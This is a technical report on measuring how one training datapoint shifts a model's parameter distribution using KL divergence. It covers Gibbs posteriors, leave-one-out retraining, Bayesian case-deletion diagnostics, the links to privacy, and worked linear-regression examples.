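# Measuring how much one training datapoint shifts a model's parameters with the Kullback-Leibler divergence

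## Trained parameters as a probability distribution

Training data attribution is the study of how individual training examples affect a machine-learning model. Most work in the field examines how a single prediction would change if one example had been missing from the training set. A broader question is how the example affected the model as a whole, which can be studied through the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training the same model twice rarely gives the same parameters, so answering the broader question means comparing two probability distributions, one over the parameters that training could produce without the example and one over those it could produce with it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, expresses the difference as a single number.

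### Why one dataset yields many models

A model is a formula with adjustable parameters. A straight line has two, a slope and an intercept. GPT-2 small, a language model, has 124 million, most of which are weights, the connection strengths in a neural network. A loss function measures how badly the model's output fits a datapoint, so a lower loss is better. Below, θ stands for the list of parameters and ℓ(θ, z) for the loss on datapoint z, which consists of an input x and a label y.

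Training searches for parameters with a low total loss. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes the usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The optimiser starts from some initial parameters. At each step it takes a small batch of datapoints, computes the gradient of their loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The initial weights and the order of the batches are normally random. Many training recipes also flip or shift images at random, and graphics processors can round the same sum differently from one run to the next.

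When a straight line is fitted under squared error, the loss has one lowest point, and every sufficiently long run ends close to it. The loss of a neural network has many low regions, and tiny disturbances determine which of them a run reaches. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier, made two copies, disturbed one slightly and finished training both on identical batches. Changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to make the copies diverge. The team measured the divergence by the loss barrier, which is the rise in loss along the straight line between the two final parameter settings. The same disturbance 0.5% of the way through training produced a far smaller barrier. Two networks can also differ only because their neurons are in a different order, but reordering the neurons to match did not lower the barriers,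 which suggests that the copies had learned different functions.

Language models vary from run to run as well. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times varying both the initial weights and the data order, five times varying only the initial weights, and five times varying only the data order. The standard deviations of the final loss were 0.0082, 0.0076 and 0.0072, respectively. Five runs each are too few to rank the two sources of randomness, but either one alone evidently produces nearly as much spread as both together.

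The noise from the random seed can be larger or smaller than the effect of the data, depending on the model and how it is trained. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) retrained models on random halves of their training sets, using many random seeds for each half. They then measured how much of the variance in the models' outputs came from the choice of half and how much came from the seed. For an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the seed contributed 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of half. The ratio was 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Both language models started every run from the same pretrained weights, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

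If changing the seed can matter more than swapping half the data, a single pair of trained models reveals very little about one datapoint. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each training run as one draw from a distribution over the final weights that training on a given dataset could yield. This is the parameter distribution, written p0 when the dataset excludes the datapoint in question and p1 when it includes it. Researchers seldom see more than a few draws. Even the *PolyPythias* (2025) collection, built to study run-to-run variation, has only ten pre-training runs at each of five model sizes.

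### The posterior and the distribution over runs

A parameter distribution can also come from Bayes' rule, with no reference to random training at all. The Bayesian starts from a prior p(θ), which states how plausible each parameter setting is before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability that the model with those parameters gives to the observed data D:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

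The spread of the posterior expresses how far the data leave the parameters undetermined, and it narrows as informative data accumulate. The spread of the distribution over training runs depends instead on the optimiser, the initial weights and the length of training. For example, if a program solves a linear regression by exact formula, every run returns the same parameters, so the distribution over runs has no spread. The posterior for the same data still has the same spread, because it doesn't depend on how the regression is solved.

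For neural networks, researchers often use retrained models in place of posterior samples. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) treats models trained from different initial weights as approximate samples from the posterior. The evidence for doing so is mixed. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, reports that the probability of SGD arriving at a particular function correlates strongly with the function's posterior probability, with smaller differences that depend on the training settings. That result concerns functions, and many parameter settings can express the same function. In *Almost Bayesian* (2025), SGD and an approximate posterior favoured different clusters of solutions until the researchers tempered the SGD distribution, that is, raised its probabilities to a power and rescaled them. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating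 the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, write that the strict claim that training samples from the posterior is "likely false" for real networks. This mismatch introduces error when retrained models are used as posterior samples.

### The Gibbs distribution

Most of the theory works with a family of distributions that contains the posterior as a special case. The Gibbs distribution, which physicists also call the Boltzmann distribution, gives each parameter setting a probability that falls exponentially with its total training loss L(θ):

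p(θ) = exp(−L(θ) / T) / Z

Here T is the temperature, and the partition function Z is the integral of exp(−L(θ) / T) over all parameter settings. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. At a high temperature, the distribution spreads over both good and mediocre settings. As the temperature falls towards zero, it concentrates on the settings with the smallest training loss. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) describes this limit as particularly interesting.

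The Gibbs distribution equals the posterior when the temperature is 1 and the total loss is the negative log-likelihood of the data plus the negative logarithm of the prior. Exponentiating the negative of that loss gives likelihood times prior, the numerator of Bayes' rule. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, is a negative log-likelihood, and so is half the squared error when the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance 1. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, acts as the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior.

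The temperature can mean different things in different papers. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) and *A Composite Bayesian Risk--Distributionally Robust Optimization Model for Stochastic Programming* (2026) both keep the prior outside the exponential, so the temperature rescales the data's loss but not the prior. Putting the prior inside, where the temperature would rescale it too, gives a different distribution unless the temperature is 1. Other papers put the average loss over N datapoints in the exponent where the formula above has the total, which is equivalent to multiplying the temperature by N.

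The prior can also be necessary for the distribution to exist. Without a prior, if some weights have no effect on the loss, exp(−L(θ) / T) stays constant along those directions, so Z is infinite and the distribution is undefined. This happens in practice. Scherlis and Belrose found pixels in a digit-recognition dataset that were blank in every validation image, so the weights attached to them could take any value without changing the outputs. A proper prior that does not depend on the data keeps Z finite.

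In *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data*, Frehr, Pontoppidan and colleagues (2026) attribute the randomness of trained parameters to initial weights and mini-batches, then assume that the parameters follow a Gibbs distribution. The best argument for this assumption comes from Langevin dynamics, a variant of gradient descent that adds random noise to every step. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes how such a process at temperature 1 samples from the posterior, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that it closely resembles SGD. However, the process is guaranteed to sample from the posterior only in the long run, and Scherlis and Belrose call the necessary running times unrealistic for deep networks. It seems safest to treat the Gibbs distribution as an idealisation that makes exact formulas possible.

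### Leave-one-out retraining

The direct way to measure what a datapoint contributed is to retrain the model without it. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace this method, leave-one-out retraining, to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who called it case deletion in 1982. Scoring all n points in a dataset takes n + 1 training runs, one on the full data and one without each point. Researchers then compare the models, usually by their loss on a test example. Comparing the parameters themselves, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call Cook's distance, is closer to this report's subject.

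With random training, the difference between two runs mixes the effect of the deletion with the effect of the random seed. Averaging over many seeds reduces the seed's effect, but halving the error takes four times as many runs. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) warns that a stable average for one deleted point may need an extremely large number of runs. *LoRIF* (2026) trained GPT-2 small on only 1,024 text sequences and examined 50 deletions under each of 50 seeds, which took 2,550 runs. To reduce noise, the full-data run and the deletion runs under each seed used the same initial weights and the same batches, except that each deletion run left the deleted sequence out of its batch.

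Mlodozeniec and colleagues write, "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy." They also show that averages can miss part of a datapoint's effect. In a small regression problem, removing one datapoint shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. Comparing means would rank that datapoint low because it misses the added variation, which comparing whole distributions detects.

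An influence function estimates, without retraining, how removing a datapoint would change the trained parameters or some output of the model. It estimates the response to a slight reduction in the datapoint's weight in the loss, then extrapolates linearly to full removal. For the parameters, it multiplies the gradient of the datapoint's loss by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves around the trained parameters.

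### The KL divergence

Comparing whole distributions requires a measure of the difference between them. The KL divergence of p from q is the average, under p, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

KL(p||q) = ∫ p(θ) log( p(θ) / q(θ) ) dθ

For a discrete quantity, such as the outcome of a coin toss, a sum replaces the integral. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same distribution. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

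Take a fair coin A, and a coin B that lands heads 90% of the time.

KL(A||B) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

KL(B||A) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

Suppose someone tosses coin A without knowing which coin it is. Each toss adds an average of KL(A||B), or 0.511 nats, to the log odds in favour of A, so after ten tosses, even odds will typically have grown to about 165 to 1. If the coin is B, evidence for B builds up more slowly. This is because tails are strong evidence against B, and they turn up in half the tosses of A but only a tenth of the tosses of B. If B had two heads, KL(A||B) would be infinite, since a single tail would rule B out, while KL(B||A) would be only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

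The KL divergence has an advantage over ordinary distance for comparing parameters, because expressing a weight in different units changes the distance between two of its values but not the divergence between two distributions over it.

### A running example

A regression with a single weight is small enough to work out by hand. The model predicts the label as θx, and the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance 1. The prior on θ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. There are three training points, all with input x = 1, and their labels are 1, 1 and 2. With half the squared error as the loss on each point and θ²/2 as the negative log-prior, up to constants, the total loss is

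L(θ) = ½(1 − θ)² + ½(1 − θ)² + ½(2 − θ)² + ½θ² = 2(θ − 1)² + 1

At temperature 1 the Gibbs distribution is therefore the posterior, a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 0.25. This is p0.

Suppose we add a fourth point with input 1 and label 3, and describe it by two numbers. The residual r is the label minus the value the model predicted before training on the point, here 3 − 1 = 2. The prediction variance s² is the variance of the prediction θx when θ is drawn from p0, here 0.25. It excludes label noise and depends on the input, so at x = 2 it would be 1. With many weights, where p0 has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, r = y − xᵀμ and s² = xᵀΣx. Frehr and colleagues use the same two quantities to describe points in linear regression, but their squared loss omits the factor ½. At temperature 1, this omission corresponds to a noise variance of ½.

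Adding the fourth point's loss, ½(3 − θ)², to the total and completing the square gives p1, a Gaussian with mean 1.4 and variance 0.2. The new point raises the weight's mean by 0.4 and slightly narrows its distribution.

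## The definition, its two directions and its meaning

Two KL divergences compare p0, the parameter distribution without a datapoint, with p1, the parameter distribution with it:

leave-one-in influence = KL(p0||p1)

sample information = KL(p1||p0)

Frehr and colleagues use KL(p0||p1) and call it the datapoint's influence. The descriptive label "leave-one-in influence" distinguishes it from influence functions. Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021) use the reverse direction, KL(p1||p0), in *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information* and call it sample information.

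Each divergence is an average over its first distribution, so the two directions are sensitive to different changes. KL(p0||p1) is large when parameter settings that were likely without the datapoint become very unlikely with it. KL(p1||p0) is large when training with the datapoint tends to produce settings that would have been very unlikely without it.

For the fourth point in the running example, with input 1 and label 3, the leave-one-in influence is 0.413 nats and the sample information is 0.332 nats. Nearly all of both comes from the shift of 0.4 in the mean. The shift contributes 0.4² / (2 × 0.2) = 0.4 to the leave-one-in influence and 0.4² / (2 × 0.25) = 0.32 to the sample information. The first is larger because it is measured relative to the narrower distribution. The change in variance adds just over 0.01 to each.

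The gap can be much wider. Suppose the new point has input 10 and label 10 instead. The model already predicted 10 on average, so the mean of the weight stays at 1. But the large input reduces the weight's variance from 0.25 to about 0.01. Most of the settings that were plausible under p0 are very unlikely under p1, which makes the leave-one-in influence large. The sample information stays modest because the settings that are likely under p1 were all plausible under p0.

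| New point | Leave-one-in influence (nats) | Sample information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, label 3 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Input 1, label 5 | 1.61 | 1.29 |
| Input 10, label 10 | 10.87 | 1.15 |

The choice of direction can reverse the ranking of two points. The point with label 5 was unlikely under the model. The point with input 10 matched the model's prediction but removes most of the remaining uncertainty. The first point scores slightly higher on sample information, but the second scores far higher on leave-one-in influence.

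### Adding a point and removing a point

Either direction of the divergence can describe adding a datapoint or removing one, because both operations involve the same two distributions. Adding the point takes the model from p0 to p1, and removing it takes the model from p1 back to p0.

The direction of the divergence matters in practice when someone scores many points. When a researcher is choosing points to add to a dataset, all the candidates share one p0, but each has its own p1. In an audit of a finished training set, the points share p1 instead, and each has its own p0. Frehr and colleagues consider a new datapoint, and Harutyunyan and colleagues consider one already in the training set, so both average over the distribution that all the points share. For Bayesian posteriors, one set of samples from that distribution is then enough to score every point.

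Both divergences also require training to produce a spread of parameters. If training is deterministic and the datapoint changes the result at all, they are infinite. Adding noise to the weights can solve this.

### Origins in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians were making this comparison decades before anyone applied it to neural networks. They call it case deletion because they call an observation a case. Cook's distance, which dates from 1977, compares only the estimated parameters, and many statisticians still compare only estimates. Jackson, White and Carpenter (2011), in *Identifying influential observations in Bayesian models by using Markov chain Monte Carlo*, define influence as the difference between the estimates with and without the case, and mention distances between posteriors only as an alternative.

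A Bayesian analysis produces a whole posterior, so comparing posteriors is a natural way to measure a datapoint's influence. *Bayesian Influence Diagnostic Methods for Parametric Regression Models* (Cho, 2009) reviews Bayesian measures of single-case influence from Johnson and Geisser's 1983 paper onwards. It divides them into measures of how a case affects the posterior over the parameters and measures of how it affects the distribution of predictions. Johnson and Geisser published measures for posteriors in the multivariate linear model in 1985. Pettit suggested the KL divergence for detecting influential observations in 1986, Carlin and Polson treated it as a utility function in 1991, and Weiss and Cook applied it to generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, in 1992.

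The KL divergence belongs to a larger family, the φ-divergences. Cho notes that statisticians have also tried the L1 distance and the χ²-divergence, which is based on squared differences between the two densities. Van der Linde found a mathematical link between the χ²-divergence and Fisher information, and counts this as a further reason to prefer the χ²-divergence to KL if one must choose. The advantage of KL is its connection to evidence and mutual information, described below.

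In 2009, Cho, Ibrahim and colleagues extended the method to models of how long patients survive, in *Bayesian Case Influence Diagnostics for Survival Models*. They measured KL(p1||p0), where p1 is the posterior on the full data. To test the method, they simulated 150 survival times and altered a few cases. One case's divergence rose from 0.0006 to 5.80 after they changed both its survival time and its covariate (the patient characteristic the model uses to predict survival). The divergences of the unaltered cases hardly changed.

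Cho and colleagues also warn that the divergence over all the parameters can overstate a case's influence on the few that matter to the analyst. In a clinical trial, for example, the analyst may care only about the treatment effect. Cho and colleagues therefore also compute the divergence between the marginal posteriors, which cover only the parameters of interest. Leaving parameters out of the comparison can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. The same caution applies to neural networks, where a datapoint may shift many weights without much effect on the predictions.

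### Translating a score into a coin

Few people have an intuition for what 0.3 nats means. Cho and colleagues use a translation that McCulloch proposed in 1989. Take a fair coin, and suppose someone describes it as landing heads with probability p. The divergence of the truth from the description is

K = ½ ln(0.5 / p) + ½ ln(0.5 / (1 − p)) = −½ ln(4p(1 − p))

Setting K equal to the datapoint's score and solving for p gives

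p = ½ [1 + √(1 − exp(−2K))]

A score of 0.223 gives p = 0.8. If that score is a datapoint's sample information, then using p0 to describe parameters that come from p1 is as inaccurate as describing a fair coin as one that lands heads 80% of the time. The true coin has to be the fair one in this comparison, because describing a coin that lands heads 80% of the time as fair gives a smaller divergence, 0.193.

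On this scale, the fourth point in the running example, whose sample information is 0.332 nats, corresponds to a coin with p = 0.85. Scores of 0.01, 1 and 3 correspond to p = 0.57, 0.965 and 0.9994. The scale spreads out small scores and compresses large ones, so it helps in judging whether a datapoint mattered at all but is poor for comparing extreme ones. In the simulation, p for the altered case rose from 0.517 to a value that Cho and colleagues report as 1. They regard a case as influential when p is far above 0.5.

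### Evidence that the point was in the training set

Kaiser, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *Laplace Sample Information*, interpret KL(p1||p0) as an expected weight of evidence. An observer who knows both distributions sees one set of trained parameters and wants to know whether the datapoint was in the training set. The log odds in favour of the truth grow on average by the sample information if it was, and by the leave-one-in influence if it was not.

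For the point with input 1 and label 3, observing one trained weight multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by a geometric average of about 1.4 if the point was present and 1.5 if it was absent, so one weight is weak evidence either way. For the point with input 10 and label 10, the factors are about 3 and about 50,000. A weight near 1 is only mild evidence that the model was trained on this point, because such weights are also common without it. But a weight of 2 would be almost impossible if the model had been trained on it, so the point's absence is usually easy to detect.

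### Mutual information between the point and the weights

Harutyunyan and colleagues arrived at sample information from a different question, which was how much information the trained weights contain about one datapoint beyond what the rest of the dataset provides. They start with a different baseline from p0. They keep all the other datapoints fixed, fill the remaining place with a random draw from the data source, and train. Averaging the resulting parameter distributions over all possible draws gives a mixture, m(θ), which describes what someone would expect the parameters to be if they knew every datapoint except this one. The pointwise conditional mutual information between the datapoint z and the weights is KL(p1||m), where p1 is the parameter distribution from training with z in the open place.

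Computing m would mean training on many possible replacements for z, and the result can have a complicated shape. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore replace it with p0, which requires only one other dataset. To see what the replacement costs, split the log ratio in two:

log( p1 / p0 ) = log( p1 / m ) + log( m / p0 )

Averaging both sides under p1 gives

KL(p1||p0) = KL(p1||m) + E_p1[ log( m / p0 ) ]

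Now average over the possible datapoints z as well. The different versions of p1 average out to m, so the last term becomes KL(m||p0), which is never negative:

E_z[ KL(p1||m) ] = E_z[ KL(p1||p0) ] − KL(m||p0) ≤ E_z[ KL(p1||p0) ]

Average sample information is therefore an upper bound on the mutual information. It exceeds the mutual information by KL(m||p0), which reflects how adding a datapoint changes the parameters when we don't know which one it is.

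The bound holds on average over datapoints, but not for every datapoint. Harutyunyan and colleagues write the inequality for a particular point, but their proof averages over the point, and Harutyunyan (2023), in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, states the result only for the average. For example, suppose the model has one parameter with two possible values, and p0 gives each a probability of 0.5. Half of all possible datapoints leave these probabilities unchanged, and the other half change them to 0.9 and 0.1. The mixture m then gives the two values probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

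| Kind of datapoint | Sample information (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves p0 unchanged | 0 | 0.087 |
| Changes p0 to 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.116 |
| Average | 0.184 | 0.102 |

Sample information is an upper bound on the information the weights contain about a datapoint only on average. A datapoint that changes nothing has no sample information, yet the weights still contain some information about it, because a different datapoint might well have changed them. A single score is therefore safer to read as a measure of how far the datapoint moved the parameters than as an upper limit on what can be learned about it from them.

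Harutyunyan and colleagues compared the mutual information with its upper bound, the sample information, on a toy dataset with two classes of 40 points each, drawn from two-dimensional Gaussian distributions. They fitted a linear regression by stochastic gradient descent for 200 passes through the data, with batches of five. For one chosen point, the mutual information was about 1.3 and the sample information about 3.0, so the bound held but was loose. One point on one small dataset can't establish how loose the bound usually is, and the comparison would take far more computation for a large network.

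### Stability across points and datasets

Sample information describes one datapoint in one dataset, but learning theorists also use the same divergence to describe a whole training algorithm. An algorithm is stable if changing one training example barely changes its output. Stability helps explain why a model performs about as well on new data as on its training data, because if no single example has much effect on the parameters, training can't have fitted them closely to the peculiarities of each example.

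Harutyunyan and colleagues describe two ways to combine the scores. KL stability, which Bassily and colleagues defined in 2016, is the largest divergence over all pairs of datasets that differ in one example. Average leave-one-out KL stability, from Feldman and Steinke in 2018, averages KL(p1||p0) over the points in a dataset, then takes the largest such average over all datasets. A few unusual examples with very large effects can make the first measure large while the second stays small.

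In the running example, sample information has no upper bound because a label can be arbitrarily large. A new point with input 1 and label 1 matches the model's average prediction exactly and scores 0.012 nats. With a label of 101, the same input would score about 800 nats. Every point in a particular dataset may still score low.

### Why a low score does not guarantee privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the output of an algorithm reveals little about any one record. Two datasets are neighbours if one of them contains a single record that the other lacks. A randomised training algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set E of possible outputs,

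P( A(D) ∈ E ) ≤ exp(ε) × P( A(D′) ∈ E )

A small ε means that nobody can learn much about whether a record was in the data, whichever parameters training produces. The condition applies in both directions, so the log ratio of p1 to p0 always lies between −ε and ε. A KL divergence is an average of such log ratios, so if the algorithm is ε-differentially private, both the leave-one-in influence and the sample information of every datapoint are at most ε.

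The reverse does not follow, partly because rare outputs that reveal the datapoint may have little effect on an average. Suppose training produces a setting from some recognisable group of parameter settings in one run in a thousand with the datapoint and one in a million without it, and that p0 and p1 otherwise have the same shape. The sample information is only about 0.006 nats, and the leave-one-in influence about 0.001. But when one of those settings appears, the odds that the datapoint was in the training set rise a thousandfold. Differential privacy would require an ε of at least 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000.

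A score also applies only to the datapoint and dataset that produced it. In the running example, the record with label 1 has a low score of 0.012, but the same training procedure would expose someone whose record had label 101. Differential privacy has to hold for both records and for every other record the dataset might have contained.

A person's record can score low simply because the dataset contains similar records. Suppose the training set holds the three original points and ten copies of the point with input 1 and label 3. Each copy then has a sample information of 0.014 nats, compared with 0.332 when there was a single copy, because the other nine supply nearly the same information. But the model has still learned from the ten copies, which together move the mean of the weight from 1 to 2.43.

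## Computing the divergence from the datapoint's own loss

Each divergence is an integral over every possible parameter setting, which we can't evaluate directly for a neural network. We can't even compute the partition function Z. But two Gibbs distributions that differ by a single datapoint share the loss on all the other data. That shared loss cancels when we divide one distribution by the other, so the ratio depends on the parameters only through the loss on that datapoint.

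### The loss identity

Write L(θ) for the total loss without the new point and ℓ(θ) for the loss on the new point. At temperature 1, the two parameter distributions are

p0(θ) = exp(−L(θ)) / Z0

p1(θ) = exp(−L(θ) − ℓ(θ)) / Z1

Taking the logarithm of their ratio removes L(θ):

log( p0(θ) / p1(θ) ) = ℓ(θ) + log( Z1 / Z0 )

The two partition functions are hard to compute separately, but their ratio is an average over p0, which we can write as E0:

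Z1 / Z0 = ∫ exp(−L(θ)) exp(−ℓ(θ)) dθ / Z0 = ∫ p0(θ) exp(−ℓ(θ)) dθ = E0[exp(−ℓ)]

Averaging the log ratio over p0 then gives the leave-one-in influence:

KL(p0||p1) = E0[ℓ] + log E0[exp(−ℓ)]

Frehr and colleagues prove this identity as a step toward comparing two versions of the same datapoint. At a temperature T other than 1, ℓ/T replaces ℓ in both terms. Using the formula only requires recording the loss on the new point for each model in a set drawn from p0, without training any model on that point.

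The derivation assumes that the total loss is a sum over datapoints, so adding a point doesn't change the weight of the others. If the exponent contains the average loss instead, adding a point also reduces the weight of the others, unless the temperature falls to compensate.

The formula is easy to check for a model with only two possible parameter settings. Suppose p0 gives each setting a probability of 0.5, and the new point has a loss of 0 under one setting and ln 9, about 2.197, under the other. The average loss is 1.099. The average of exp(−ℓ) is (1 + 1/9)/2 = 0.556, and its logarithm is −0.588. The influence is therefore 1.099 − 0.588 = 0.511 nats. Training on the point changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, so the influence equals the divergence of the fair coin from the biased one in the earlier example.

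Adding a constant to ℓ raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount, so a high loss does not by itself make a point influential. Jensen's inequality shows what does. Because the exponential function is convex, the average of exp(−ℓ) is at least exp(−E0[ℓ]). Taking logarithms gives

log E0[exp(−ℓ)] ≥ −E0[ℓ]

so the influence is never negative. It is zero only if the loss is the same for every parameter setting that p0 allows. In the running example, a point with input 0 and label 10 has a loss of 50 whatever the weight is, because the model always predicts 0. The model is badly wrong about this point, but no value of the weight would do better, so training on it changes nothing.

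### Half the variance of the loss

If the loss varies only slightly across p0, a simpler formula is nearly as good. Expanding the second term of the identity in cumulants, which are statistics that describe the shape of a distribution, gives

log E0[exp(−ℓ)] = −E0[ℓ] + ½ Var0[ℓ] − κ3/6 + …

Var0[ℓ] is the variance of the loss across p0, and κ3 is the average cubed deviation of the loss from its mean. The average loss cancels, and dropping κ3 and everything after it leaves the variance rule:

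KL(p0||p1) ≈ ½ Var0[ℓ]

On this reading, a point is influential when plausible models disagree about how well they fit it.

The sign of κ3 usually determines the direction of the error. Under squared error, a few settings tend to have a much higher loss than the rest, which makes κ3 positive and the rule's estimate too high. The opposite case, where a few settings have a much lower loss than the rest, may matter more for neural networks. Suppose 1% of the models drawn from p0 fit the point perfectly, with a loss of 0, and the other 99% have a loss of 5. The variance is only about 0.25, so the rule gives 0.12 nats. The true influence is 0.86 nats, because training on the point raises the share of models that fit it from 1% to 60%. The rule can therefore underestimate the influence of a point that few parameter settings fit before training on it.

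### The reverse direction and the conditional predictive ordinate

Sample information averages the opposite log ratio over p1. With E1 for that average,

KL(p1||p0) = −E1[ℓ] − log E0[exp(−ℓ)]

This version needs models from both distributions. To use only models trained with the point, note that multiplying p1 by exp(ℓ) and rescaling gives back p0. The same steps as before then show that E0[exp(−ℓ)] = 1 / E1[exp(ℓ)], and so

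KL(p1||p0) = log E1[exp(ℓ)] − E1[ℓ]

Cho and colleagues reached an equivalent formula for Bayesian models and related it to an older diagnostic, the conditional predictive ordinate (CPO). The CPO is the probability, or the probability density for a continuous label, that the model gives to a point's label after training on all the other points. When ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(y | x, θ), the CPO is simply E0[exp(−ℓ)]. The formula becomes

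KL(p1||p0) = E1[ log p(y | x, θ) ] − log CPO

The CPO is defined using models trained without the point, but the relation above lets us compute it from models trained with the point, as 1 / E1[1 / p(y | x, θ)]. One set of posterior samples is therefore enough. However, the average of 1 / p(y | x, θ) can be unstable because a few samples with a very high loss may dominate it.

The same family of measures is still used outside machine learning. *Bayesian Tendon Breakage Localization under Model Uncertainty Using Distributed Fiber Optic Sensors* (Andrés Arcones, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compares posteriors with and without groups of strain measurements to find which groups most affect a model of broken steel tendons in concrete.

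Pratola, George and McCulloch (2023), in *Influential Observations in Bayesian Regression Tree Models*, use the CPO on its own, treating a large 1/CPO as a sign of a problematic observation. However, a point can have a large 1/CPO and a small divergence. The point with input 0 and label 10 has a very small CPO because the model predicts it so badly, but both of its divergences are zero.

The relation between the two is clearest on a logarithmic scale. Rearranging the formulas for the two directions gives

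E0[ℓ] − KL(p0||p1) = −log CPO = E1[ℓ] + KL(p1||p0)

So −log CPO lies between the point's expected loss before training on it and its expected loss afterwards. The leave-one-in influence is how far −log CPO falls below the expected loss before training, and the sample information is how far it exceeds the expected loss afterwards. For the point with input 1 and label 3 in the running example, the expected loss is 2.125 before training on it and 1.380 afterwards, and −log CPO is 1.712, leaving out a constant that all three share. The leave-one-in influence is therefore 0.413 and the sample information is 0.332, as before.

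Adding the two gaps gives

KL(p0||p1) + KL(p1||p0) = E0[ℓ] − E1[ℓ]

The two divergences sum to the fall in the point's own expected loss, here 0.745. Neither divergence can be negative, so neither can exceed that fall. Under the Gibbs assumption, a datapoint therefore cannot shift the parameter distribution without lowering its own expected loss. The fall is a simple check on any computed score, because computing it only requires averaging the point's loss over models trained with and without the point.

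### Adding the point gradually

A datapoint need not enter the training set all at once. Suppose its loss enters the total with a weight w, so that the parameter distribution is proportional to exp(−L(θ) − wℓ(θ)). At w = 0 this is p0, and at w = 1 it is p1. Write Ew for the average at weight w. The derivative of log E0[exp(−wℓ)] with respect to w is −Ew[ℓ], and integrating from 0 to 1 turns the two formulas into

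KL(p0||p1) = ∫₀¹ (E0[ℓ] − Ew[ℓ]) dw

KL(p1||p0) = ∫₀¹ (Ew[ℓ] − E1[ℓ]) dw

On a graph of the point's expected loss against its weight, the curve falls from E0[ℓ] at weight 0 to E1[ℓ] at weight 1. The two divergences are areas within a rectangle of width 1 and height E0[ℓ] − E1[ℓ]. The leave-one-in influence is the area above the curve, and the sample information is the area below it. The areas are equal if the curve is a straight line, and the leave-one-in influence is larger if the curve drops steeply and then levels off. In the example where only 1% of models fitted the point, the curve starts shallow and then steepens, so the sample information (2.09 nats) is larger than the leave-one-in influence (0.86 nats).

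At each weight, the curve falls at a rate equal to the variance of the loss across the models at that weight. The variance rule therefore amounts to replacing the curve with a straight line that has the curve's slope at w = 0. Drawing the line from w = 1 instead, with the curve's slope there, gives an estimate of sample information equal to half the variance of the loss across p1.

The slope at w = 1 is itself a Bayesian diagnostic. In *Assessment of locally influential observations in Bayesian models*, Millar and Stewart (2007) slightly reduced the weight of one observation and measured the KL divergence between the original and reweighted posteriors. At full weight this divergence and its first derivative are both zero, so they used its second derivative, which they call the observation's local influence. If the observations are independent given the parameters, the local influence equals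 the posterior variance of the observation's log-likelihood. Influence functions are also based on a slight change of weight, but Millar and Stewart's measure describes the change in the whole posterior.

In linear regression, lowering a point's weight has the same effect on the posterior as assuming its label is noisier. Halving the weight is equivalent to doubling the label's noise variance. For counts and yes-or-no outcomes, Millar and Stewart similarly interpret the variance of the log-likelihood as sensitivity to a small error in the observation's assumed spread.

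Van der Linde (2007), in *Local Influence on Posterior Distributions under Multiplicative Modes of Perturbation*, derives the same result and avoids a technical problem. A likelihood raised to a fractional power no longer integrates to one over the possible labels, and Millar and Stewart ignore the missing normalizing constant. Van der Linde instead uses the weight to blend two complete models, one with the observation and one without it. Multiplying powers of the two densities gives the variance of the log-likelihood. Adding the densities in varying proportions gives a different local measure, which exactly equals the χ²-divergence between p1 and p0 with a suitable choice of blend. Van der Linde prefers the χ²-divergence because of this link.

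### Formulas for linear regression

In linear regression with Gaussian noise of variance 1 and a Gaussian p0, the residual r and the prediction variance s² determine both divergences, however many weights the model has. Under p0, the model's error on the new point is Gaussian with mean r and variance s². The loss is half the squared error, so

E0[ℓ] = ½ (r² + s²)

E0[exp(−ℓ)] = (1 + s²)^(−½) exp( −r² / (2(1 + s²)) )

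Substituting these into the loss identity gives

KL(p0||p1) = ½ [ s² − ln(1 + s²) + r²s² / (1 + s²) ]

Training on the point divides both the residual and the prediction variance by 1 + s². The expected loss afterwards follows from the same expression as before, with the new values in place of r and s², and the reverse direction is

KL(p1||p0) = ½ [ ln(1 + s²) − s² / (1 + s²) + r²s² / (1 + s²)² ]

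In both formulas, the part without r comes from the distribution narrowing, and the part with r comes from its mean shifting. The variance rule gives ½r²s² + ¼s⁴.

The table applies these formulas to four possible new points in the running example. The first three have a residual of 2. The last column is half the variance of the loss across p1.
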